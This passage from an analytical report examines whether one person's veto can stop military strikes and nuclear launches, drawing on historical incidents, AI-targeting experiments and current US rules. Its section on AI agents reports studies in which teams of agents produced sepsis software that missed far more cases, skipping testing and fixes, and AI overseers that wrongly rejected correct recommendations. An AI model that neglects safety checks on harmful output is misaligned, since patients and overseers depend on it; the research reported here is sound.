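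A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is careless. If 5 percent of proposed strikes are wrongful, a perfect approver would approve 95 percent. But if an approver approves 98 percent, at least three-fifths of the wrongful strikes go ahead, even if every refusal is correct. A command therefore needs to estimate the error rate before it can interpret the approval rate, and planted errors like those Bunn proposes for simulated queues could help it do so.

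Operators also struggle to learn from results that arrive late. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command a simulated naval battle with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Real commanders have more training than these video-game players, but they may wait months to learn whether a target was wrong, and more than two systems may have contributed to the error.

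### When the checkers are AI agents

AI agents don't get tired, so a command might use them to review more targets than people can. But agents working in teams can also fail to take responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents, but followed the ethical standards their developers had trained into them less closely.

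*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases, but also a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between the two. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

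With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A command therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team safe on one task will be safe on another.

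Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, discover that it harmed patients, and fix the harm they discovered. They often kept to their own part of the work. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher on safety than a team. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated that this gap fell to about four points among runs that matched on testing, discovery and attempted fixes, and that these behaviors therefore accounted for 84 percent of it.

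That estimate is suggestive but not conclusive. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether each behavior had occurred, with information about how safe the finished software was. The same behaviors also explained the gap much less clearly in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked much better, though not with every model.

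The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager agent shared with the team. The specification alone barely changed how often agents tested for harm or discovered it, but seemed to work by making their individual decisions more cautious.

These teams were building software, not approving strikes, and all used Claude models. But the results suggest that if each AI reviewer in a chain is responsible for only its own part of a target folder, nobody may check whether the target as a whole makes sense. A designated lead would address that, but would also make the whole team more vulnerable to one agent's mistakes.

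AI overseers can also fail by rejecting too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 19 restaurant recommendations to check against customer reviews. Each recommendation had a correct version and a version that broke one of the user's requirements, and the reviews always contained the evidence of the error. They also varied how much detail the overseer saw about the steps the first model had supposedly taken to reach the recommendation.

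The overseers caught at least 99 percent of errors at every level of detail, although the researchers had expected that a detailed account might fool them into accepting errors. But when the reviews did not indicate which restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations when given no account and 60 percent when given a detailed one. For one open model, Qwen3-Next, the share rose from 58 percent to 96 percent, and the model was almost as confident when wrongly rejecting a recommendation as when correctly accepting one.

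Labelling each review with the restaurant's name cut wrongful rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models most affected by detail, but those models still wrongly rejected more recommendations as the account grew longer. The labels had much less effect on the two Claude models, though without labels they rejected 22 to 37 percent of correct recommendations.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are wrong, the detailed account is worth including only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Most target lists should contain far fewer errors. If 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, the detailed account would prevent fewer than one missed error on average and add about 200 wrongful rejections, so a missed error would have to be about 285 times as bad. People would then have to recheck those 200 correct targets, using up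 the time the AI overseer was supposed to save.

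## Whether a veto, once given, stops the action

In August 1962, the crew of an American B-52 carrying thermonuclear weapons made a navigation error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles on a course toward the Soviet Union. Radar controllers in Alaska noticed the error when the bomber was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, and radioed the crew to turn. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) treats the incident as a close call, but it is also an example of a stop order that worked.

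The message reached the crew in time, and they accepted that the controllers could redirect them. Only one aircraft had to be told, and it could turn around. An approver's refusal must meet the same conditions: it must arrive before the action, the people carrying out the action must treat it as binding, it must reach every route by which the action could go ahead, and the action must still be reversible. Some doubts are never transmitted, like the analyst's note about Minab, which was in a tool with no link to the target database.

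The time in which a stop order can still work depends heavily on the weapon. The table uses estimates for American nuclear forces from *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018).

| Weapon | Time after the President's order | Can anyone call it back after that? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman missiles in silos | Under 5 minutes to launch | No |
| Submarine missiles | About 15 minutes to launch | No |
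| Bombers on full alert | About 8 hours to near the target country's border | Yes, until they release their weapons |

The general who heads Strategic Command, which runs these forces, would normally receive the launch order at the same moment as the crews. Strategic Command could rush out a termination order, but Blair thought it would almost certainly arrive too late. If Strategic Command had taken over the Pentagon's job of sending the launch order, it could withhold the order and would not have to cancel it before the crews acted.

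A stop order also needs a working connection. In October 2010, a control center in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The Air Force said the public was never in danger, and nobody was trying to launch or stop anything. But during that time, the center could not have sent those missiles a stop command.

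### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons can't simply make them easy to stop, because an enemy might exploit whatever makes stopping them easy. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. He told the Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) that a President must always be able to use the weapons, even after a devastating attack, and that nobody must ever set one off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If a President lets lower commanders fire on their own authority, an enemy can't disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a confused officer might start a nuclear war.

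The locks on Minuteman missiles show that the Air Force at first favored being able to launch over being able to block a launch. Before launching, a crew had to unlock the missiles with an eight-digit code. Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the code was eight zeros, which every crew knew. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever launched or enabled a missile. In reply, Blair (2015) cited a 1973 manual in which the switches were normally set to zeros, and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 supports his main point, because it describes removing the code from the control centers so that they could no longer launch independently.

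Part of the reason for the change was that the command wanted to save money by having fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That would have broken the rule that two people must always watch each other, so the Air Force used a real lock instead. According to Blair, officers had been sleeping on duty for years anyway. Feaver calls this sort of thing the "paradox of control", in which tighter rules from above give people below more reason to work around them, often without their superiors knowing.

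The Soviet Union put more weight on preventing a wrongful launch by requiring several leaders to agree. In War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the political scientist Brendan Green argues that this was expensive. The Soviets bought extra forces and warning systems to make up for the risk of losing a leader, and the requirement also led their General Staff to press hard for the ability to launch on warning. Brzezinski told President Carter that the three men he thought were involved would have to stay in constant touch, with "no separate vacations", or the Soviets would struggle to retaliate under attack.

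Green uses this history to argue against adding vetoes to the American system. The argument is strongest when missiles are already on their way. A President considering a first strike usually has more time, although Green gives the counterexample of a North Korean missile force about to fire.

### What one crew's refusal does

A Minuteman crew is two officers in an underground control center, each with a key, who must turn their keys together. At the Delta One center in South Dakota, now a museum, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The two turns count as one vote, and the missiles launch only after a second vote arrives from another control center or an airborne command post.

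*The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, gives the reasons for this arrangement. Requiring a second vote prevents one crew from launching on its own. A control center can also try to inhibit a launch, but several other centers can override it if the launch is authorized. One crew's refusal is therefore a strong check on a single rogue crew but a very weak one on several crews obeying an order. The override works the same way whether a crew blocks the launch out of conscience or because an enemy has bribed it.

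*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, works out what this means for a squadron of 50 missiles with five crews. Votes from two crews are enough to launch, so three crews, or six officers, could all refuse and the missiles would still launch. To block the launch, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse. Approval is serial within a crew, because both officers must agree, but the crews are closer to alternative paths. If each officer independently refused one order in five, a given crew would vote to launch 64 percent of the time, and the squadron would still launch 94 percent of the time.

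Backup routes weaken a refusal further. Even if an enemy had compromised every crew in a missile field, an aircraft with its own launch control system could send the command by radio. Every six hours, a crew must answer a prompt, and if nobody does so within ten minutes, the missiles switch to accepting a launch command from such an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that silence alone doesn't launch the missiles. Someone must still send valid codes, and any other control center can answer the prompt, but a launch can proceed without the silent crew.

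The Air Force also has a reliability program that, according to Wiese, removes officers who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as those who seem more likely to launch without orders. This is sensible if every order is justified, but when an order isn't, the program will already have removed some of the people most likely to object.

### Checking the order, not the decision

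Most of the people who handle a nuclear launch order check whether it is genuine, not whether the President should have given it. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) quotes President Johnson offering their role as a reassurance in 1964: "Two or more men must independently decide the order has been given".

The President chooses an option and reads out a code from a card to prove his or her identity. Officers in the Pentagon's command center compare the code with their own record, then turn the choice into a coded message about 150 characters long, which Knight-Boyle says they could send within a minute. Launch crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and check that its codes match those in the message. These checks should stop a forged order, but they would not stop a genuine order based on a false alarm.

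A recent Congressional Research Service summary states that the President does not need military leaders or Congress to agree to the order, and that neither can overrule it. Blair adds that, contrary to a common belief, the Secretary of Defense does not confirm the order.

The law provides one exception. Officers can refuse an illegal order, Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed Strategic Command, told senators, as reported in PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017). But officers in underground control centers don't know why the President gave the order, so they can't judge whether it's legal. That leaves the judgment to the head of Strategic Command and the few senior officers at the command center who take the President's call. Even they might not refuse outright, because Kehler told Knight-Boyle that their duty would be to ask for more information.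 The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. An officer who wrongly refuses a legal order could face severe punishment, up to death in wartime.

Informal resistance might matter more than any of this. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from President Nixon. Green cites a former submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. Blair expected submarine crews to surface and confirm an order that arrived without a prior alert. But Knight-Boyle points out that Schlesinger's instruction was not binding, and officers have time for such questions only if no attack seems to be on its way. They would therefore have the least room to object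 during a false alarm.

### A submarine, a cruiser and a phone alert

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov vetoed the launch when the other two were in favor.

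The evidence for this is thin and comes largely from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, who gave his account decades later. Orlov recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov's account describes a conversation rather than a vote. Other veterans of the mission have questioned whether Savitsky came so close to firing. Arkhipov was the submarine brigade's chief of staff and Savitsky's equal in rank, so his opinion would have carried weight with or without a formal rule. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov focused on a later moment, when American aircraft flew low over the surfaced submarine, firing their guns and dazzling the men on the bridge.

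It is therefore unclear whether Arkhipov had a veto or, like Petrov, only influence. Either would have been easy to exercise, because the captain was in the same small submarine, nobody had fired anything, and no other crew could launch that torpedo.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew toward the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that an officer in the ship's command center told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. Other crew members kept reporting that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. Rogers fired, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

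The warning was correct and reached the right person before the missiles left. But Rogers could weigh it against the other information he had and set it aside. Nobody in the room had the power to make the ship hold fire until someone had settled the question. By Fogarty's estimate, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to shoot. The captain of a nearby frigate, David Carlson, also doubted that the aircraft was a threat, and later wrote that he had not pressed the *Vincennes* to look again.

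Officials in Hawaii agreed almost at once that their missile alert was a mistake, but they could not retract it quickly. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the state's emergency agency sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that said "This is not a drill". Knight-Boyle writes that an employee pressed the wrong button, which was the agency's first explanation. Federal investigators later reported that the employee had sent the alert deliberately, after mistaking a recorded exercise message for a real warning.

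Within about three minutes, the military had told the agency that there was no missile. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped the system from sending it to more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, so staff had to decide what kind of correction to send, check with the federal emergency agency and write the text. The governor was slow to post his own correction because he didn't know his Twitter password. The agency's correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

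One person sent the alert with a few clicks from a menu. Correcting it took several people and much improvising, because nobody had planned for a correction. A military chain can have the same imbalance if commanders rehearse firing but seldom calling it off.

### What happens when nobody answers

Every authorization chain has a default, which is what happens if an approver says nothing. According to the National Security Archive, the "Positive Control" system that President Eisenhower approved in 1958 let nuclear bombers fly to points near Soviet territory, where they waited for orders to attack or return. If the radios failed, the bombers would not attack, so losing contact had the same effect as a refusal.

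Other defaults work the opposite way. Before firing, Rogers told his superior that he would shoot down the approaching aircraft at 20 miles unless it turned away. His superior agreed but told him to warn it first. Rogers let the aircraft come closer than that, but the plan still treated a lack of response as a reason to fire. The *Vincennes* sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, so the pilots could not know that their silence mattered.

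A schedule can work as a default without anyone intending it. Staff at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an Atlas missile toward the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October 1962, the day before the confrontation with B-59, in a test planned before the crisis. Others at the base were preparing missiles to carry nuclear warheads, and Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack. Toton and Scouras, drawing on Sagan's research, report that officials in Washington did not know about it. The test would go ahead without their approval unless one of them remembered it and stopped it.

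The default matters a great deal when an operator is busy or hard to reach. Suppose an operator recognises 80 percent of wrongful actions and refuses 5 percent of justified ones, but answers in time in only half of cases.

| If the operator doesn't answer | Wrongful actions that go ahead | Justified actions halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action stops | 10% | 52.5% |
| The action proceeds | 60% | 2.5% |

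The operator has the same judgment and formal veto in both rows, but wrongful actions go ahead six times as often under the second rule. The first rule is safer for people near the target, but it halts more than half of the justified actions. Few commanders would accept that for long, and the rest would probably look for a way around the operator. If the operator always answered in time, the two rules would give identical results, with 20 percent of wrongful actions going ahead and 5 percent of justified ones halted. A command that wants speed without weakening the veto could therefore start by giving its approvers fewer cases or more time.

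### How faster steps shorten the window

AI speeds up the steps of an authorization chain much more than it speeds up second thoughts. A person still needs time to feel uneasy about an image, open the folder and find someone to call. Suppose doubts about a strike are equally likely to arise at any point in the 30 minutes after approval, and a stop order takes three minutes to reach the crew. If the crew fires 33 minutes after approval, every stop order arrives in time. If software cuts the interval to 18 minutes, half arrive in time, and at six minutes only one in ten does.

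Speeding up the stop order helps only a little. With a six-minute interval, cutting the order's travel time from three minutes to one raises the share of orders that arrive in time from 10 percent to 17 percent. Most of the orders that arrive too late do so because the doubts behind them arise after the weapon has been released.

How much time remains for a late veto depends on where in the chain the software saves time. If it builds target lists faster but the interval between approval and firing stays the same, a late objector has as much time as before. If it automatically sends the fire order once someone approves, as Maven now can, it shortens the time for a stop order. A command could speed up target lists without automating the fire order, or program a delay before the order goes out, but either would give up some of the speed it bought.

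Nuclear warning leaves hardly any time to save. Knight-Boyle cites estimates that a President would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair put it at six minutes or less in some cases, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds. He also said Strategic Command tries to gain time by starting the process before anyone has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a missile has left the ground. This gives the President more time but less evidence. AI that predicted launches from early signs would have the same effect, and might start the process more often on false alarms.

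Shanahan wants leaders to know what part AI played in the intelligence they receive, but he also warns that a real crisis might leave them no time to ask. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to ask where the report came from, but a President with six minutes might have to choose between asking that and hearing the options.

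## Rules and designs meant to keep one person able to stop an action

Rules on military AI usually call for human involvement, but they differ widely in how much power they give people. A rule may require a human decision, so that nothing happens until a person consents. It may go further and give one person a veto. Or it may require only human presence, meaning that people take part somewhere, perhaps without the power to stop anything.

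The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains two common terms. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until an operator has selected and authorized the target. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can choose a target and attack without consent, but the operator can step in to stop it. Neither term specifies whether a particular person in a chain of several can stop a strike that the rest support.

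### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, stressed that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and the revision did not change either point.

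The directive does include some ways to stop a weapon. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. These provisions help when a weapon doesn't work as intended, but they do little when it correctly carries out a mistaken order, such as when a missile accurately hits a school that someone wrongly chose as a target.

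Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. These serial approvals apply to a type of weapon and take place long before anyone picks a target.

A larger gap is that the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Software that builds and ranks a target list, as Maven does, probably falls mostly outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-run chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would close the gap.

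President Trump ordered an update of the directive, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the update was due by early September, so some of the 2023 wording may since have changed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. An operator must choose the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, but can only interrupt an operator-supervised one.

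Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January Pentagon AI memo had "apparently" dropped the requirement for human judgment. That reading looks too strong, since Trump's June memorandum treats the directive containing that requirement as still in force.

The same memorandum removes one possible veto by requiring the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or prevent its use. There is a good case for this, because a supplier that could switch off a system in mid-operation would hold a veto without being in the chain of command, and an enemy might find a way to use that veto. But the memorandum gives no one inside the chain a matching power. It calls for systems to be "controllable", meaning that it must be possible to monitor them and take corrective action, and does not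 specify who should be able to do so.

Allied standards are about as vague. According to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. An army could meet either standard by having a commander sign a list.

### Proposals in Congress

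The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that nobody has defined "human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress. ARI wants a human operator to approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This comes closest of the available wordings to an effective veto, because it covers what the approver knows as well as what they may do.

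In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a more detailed framework into its draft of the annual defense act for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the controls would cover not only weapons but also the decision-support systems used to plan strikes in Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

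The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Another bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. The commander would have a veto but is usually the person who sees the least of the evidence.

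On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put AI limits into the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The 2026 act did much less. Its section on the directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*) covers notification of waivers and legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress may learn more about what the Pentagon approves, but the section doesn't help an operator stop an action.

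### Nuclear pledges

In section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. If everyone in the launch chain refused to act, nothing would launch, but if only one crew refuses, others can still launch. The law therefore protects a collective veto rather than an individual one.

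In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not specify who could stop that decision, and it places no limits on the use of AI in the warning that leads to it.

The American pledge of May 2026 is broader. In a report to a conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and carrying out a President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Including the information matters because a false warning could lead a President to a mistaken decision even if no AI system makes the decision. Still, a person who reads an AI system's summary to the President is "in the loop" even if that person had no way to notice an error. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers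 have no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls the principle necessary but clearly insufficient. He quotes the head of U.S. Strategic Command telling Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball wants nuclear states to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and to build in "firebreaks" that block any step toward nuclear use without human approval. Those measures would prevent a machine from launching by itself, but a President who believed a false alarm could still order a launch, because the order would itself be the required human approval.

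The Senate draft for 2027 would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

### The United Nations

Nuclear pledges assume that a person will decide at the last moment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier, after AI had identified the targets. Their maker said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". In such an attack, the last human decision is to release the swarm into an area, so no one can object to a particular target after the drones find it.

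Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote in mid-November 2026, a week before governments were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued that new rules are needed because existing international law governs human decisions and fails to cover attacks like this one.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, which Kimball quotes. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems using AI will stay under human oversight and will not "autonomously initiate" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

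| Rule or statement | Human decision | Veto for one person | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not for every attack | Operators can switch a weapon off, but get no veto over targets | Pentagon policy, under revision |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Unspecified "human judgment" | Operators can intervene or terminate | Draft |
| HALO Act | Yes | For the commander | Bill |
| 2025 defense act, section 1638 | Human action needed to carry out a launch order | No | Policy statement in law |
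| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Yes | No | Political statement |
| U.S. nuclear pledge (May 2026) | People take part in informing and executing the decision | No | Political pledge |

### Who checks compliance

Even a well-worded rule needs people to enforce it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees Responsible AI, the department's program for keeping its AI lawful and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that the office had trouble with staffing and coordination. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites GAO's finding that three of the ten authorized positions were filled in February.

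At that time the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in post. That ratio slightly overstates the office's workload, because the services and agencies do most of the detailed work. But that arrangement makes coordination more important, and GAO had to recommend that the office define who does what in its coordinating forum and how often the forum meets. The office also lost rank in August 2025, when its head began reporting to an under secretary instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

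According to Liang, the Senate draft would assign testing of AI weapons under realistic conditions to another Pentagon office, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The bystander and automation experiments support their concern, since people in them often could have acted but didn't.

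### A separate source for one approver

Commands can act without waiting for better laws by changing what approvers see, when they see it and what happens if they object. The most valuable change is probably to give the veto holder evidence through a separate channel from everyone else's.

Suppose 10 percent of wrongful actions look correct to everyone who reads the shared folder, and each approver independently misses 20 percent of the rest. By the earlier formula for shared errors, three approvers miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or 10.7 percent of wrongful actions. Adding a fourth approver who reads the same folder lowers this to 10.1 percent.

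If one of the original three approvers has a separate source, that person also catches 80 percent of the hidden errors, and the chain misses 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or 2.7 percent, of all errors. The table also shows how many justified actions each chain halts if every approver wrongly halts 5 percent of them.

| Chain | Wrongful actions missed | Justified actions halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three approvers, one source | 10.7% | 14.3% |
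| Four approvers, one source | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Three approvers, one with a separate source | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| The same, if the separate source doubles that person's wrongful halts | 2.7% | 18.8% |

The last row, with the doubled error rate, matters because a separate source will sometimes disagree with the first for no good reason. Even at that rate, a chain with a separate source halts about as many justified actions as one with a fourth approver, and misses about a quarter as many wrongful ones. If 50 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrongful, the fourth approver blocks about 141 more justified strikes for each wrongful strike prevented, compared with about 11 for the separate source at the doubled error rate.

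The separate source can also be wrong. If it independently fails to show 10 percent of errors too, the chain misses 3.8 percent, still far less than 10.1 percent.

The nuclear false alarms are the best real-world evidence for this design. In November 1979, SAC and the Pentagon dismissed the false attack warning because their direct sensor feeds did not pass through NORAD's faulty display. At Minab, a business directory would have been enough as a separate source. The source must be separate because a second screen that draws on the same target database, or a second AI model that reads the same entry, would leave the chain near 10 percent.

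The chain now depends heavily on one person, who may be careless, mistaken or bribed by an enemy. If that person consents to everything, the chain's miss rate rises from 2.7 percent to 13.6 percent. Losing any one of three approvers who share a source has the same result, though, so the command is no worse off than it would have been. A bribed approver in a serial chain can't force a strike through but can block justified strikes, which is a more serious problem when the chain defends against an attack.

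### Judging before seeing what others think

An approver who sees four approvals and a machine's label before opening the image may never form an independent opinion. A command could set the software to hide the label and the earlier approvals until the approver has looked at the evidence and recorded a judgment.

A written rule probably won't be enough, because the Australian nurses almost never did the independent double checks their hospital required. In the simulation, when nurses did check separately, pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone.

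Recording a first judgment also doesn't stop people from abandoning it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before they saw any advice, and still changed some of their answers afterwards. But the record preserves the doubt for other people to see, which the sixth approver in the truck example needed to stop the strike.

This is slower because people have to examine the image without the label that was meant to save them that work. To save time, a command could require it for only a random sample of targets. Choosing only the targets that look sensitive would save more time, but it would have missed Minab, which was a routine entry.

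### Showing which approvals share a source

The software could show, beside the list of approvals, how many separate sources they rest on, for example "four approvals, one source". In the truck example, whether an approver with a doubt should consent or halt the strike depends on that number.

This takes little effort, and it would have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, where officials rejected the report soon after they learned that AI had generated it. The target-selection records described in the Senate draft and the HALO Act would supply much of the information needed. Congress seems to want them mainly for supervision and later review, but an approver needs them before the strike.

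The evidence for this design is indirect, and labels are easy to ignore. Commanders bypassed the warnings about outdated intelligence before Minab. If nearly every target carried the words "one source", people would soon stop reading them. The label would work better if a command also required a minimum number of separate sources, such as two for any building.

### A named owner, and protection for objectors

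The AWACS crew over Iraq had two controllers who could each regard the helicopters as the other's job. Making one named person responsible for the decision to stop removes that ambiguity. When Srinivasan and colleagues tested teams of AI agents, naming a safety lead also helped the most. Assigning responsibility may not achieve much by itself, since pilots who were told in an experiment that they were accountable checked no better than others. The responsible person also needs the separate evidence and enough time to read it.

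Giving one person this job might make everyone else less careful. A command can limit the damage by letting the other approvers keep their vetoes, so that the owner must review the action but others can still refuse it.

The design must also specify what happens if the owner is wrong to refuse. One option is to let a senior officer overrule the refusal, but only after personally examining the evidence and recording a reason. The owner can then only delay the action, which is not strictly a veto. For a planned strike, an hour's delay may be nearly as good as a veto because it gives someone time to examine the evidence. It would be much less useful to a ship's captain with under four minutes to decide. American missile crews face a harsher form of override. When a crew tries to inhibit a launch, other control centers can overrule it without considering its reasons.

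Objecting also has to be safe, since in the volunteer's dilemma, reducing the burden on objectors makes it less likely that everyone stays silent. The HALO Act would protect whistleblowers, but that mainly helps people who report a problem afterwards. An approver needs to know beforehand that refusing in good faith won't count against a promotion. The Navy's gunnery drill is a good model because anyone may call "Silence" without first proving that the danger is real.

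Braver approvers will stop more justified actions too, so protection matters most for the people with the best evidence. Suppose that protection halves each person's miss rate to 10 percent but doubles wrongful halts to 10 percent. If three approvers rely on one source, missed wrongful actions fall only from 10.7 percent to 10.1, because the three may all be reading the same false entry, while halted justified actions rise from 14 percent to 27. If one approver has a separate source and only that person is protected, the chain's miss rate falls by half, from 2.7 percent to 1.4, and wrongful halts rise only to 19 percent.

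### Stopping when nobody answers

If an action stops whenever the approver doesn't reply, an overloaded approver can't let a strike through by missing a request. The Department of Defense already applies a similar principle to weapons, which must end an attack or require operator input when they can't stay within their limits. A command could apply the same principle to approvals.

The main drawback of requiring a person's approval is delay when the target is a building in a planned strike, but in defense against incoming missiles it could be the loss of a ship. The directive makes some allowance for this by exempting from its senior review certain defensive weapons, which an operator supervises but does not have to authorize shot by shot.

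Requiring people to reply before an action can proceed is riskiest in nuclear deterrence, where an enemy could block retaliation by jamming radios or killing those people. This is a strong objection to giving several officials a veto over a response to an attack. It is a weaker objection to Kimball's firebreaks, because an American launch already needs a President's order and the firebreaks would not require waiting for anyone else.

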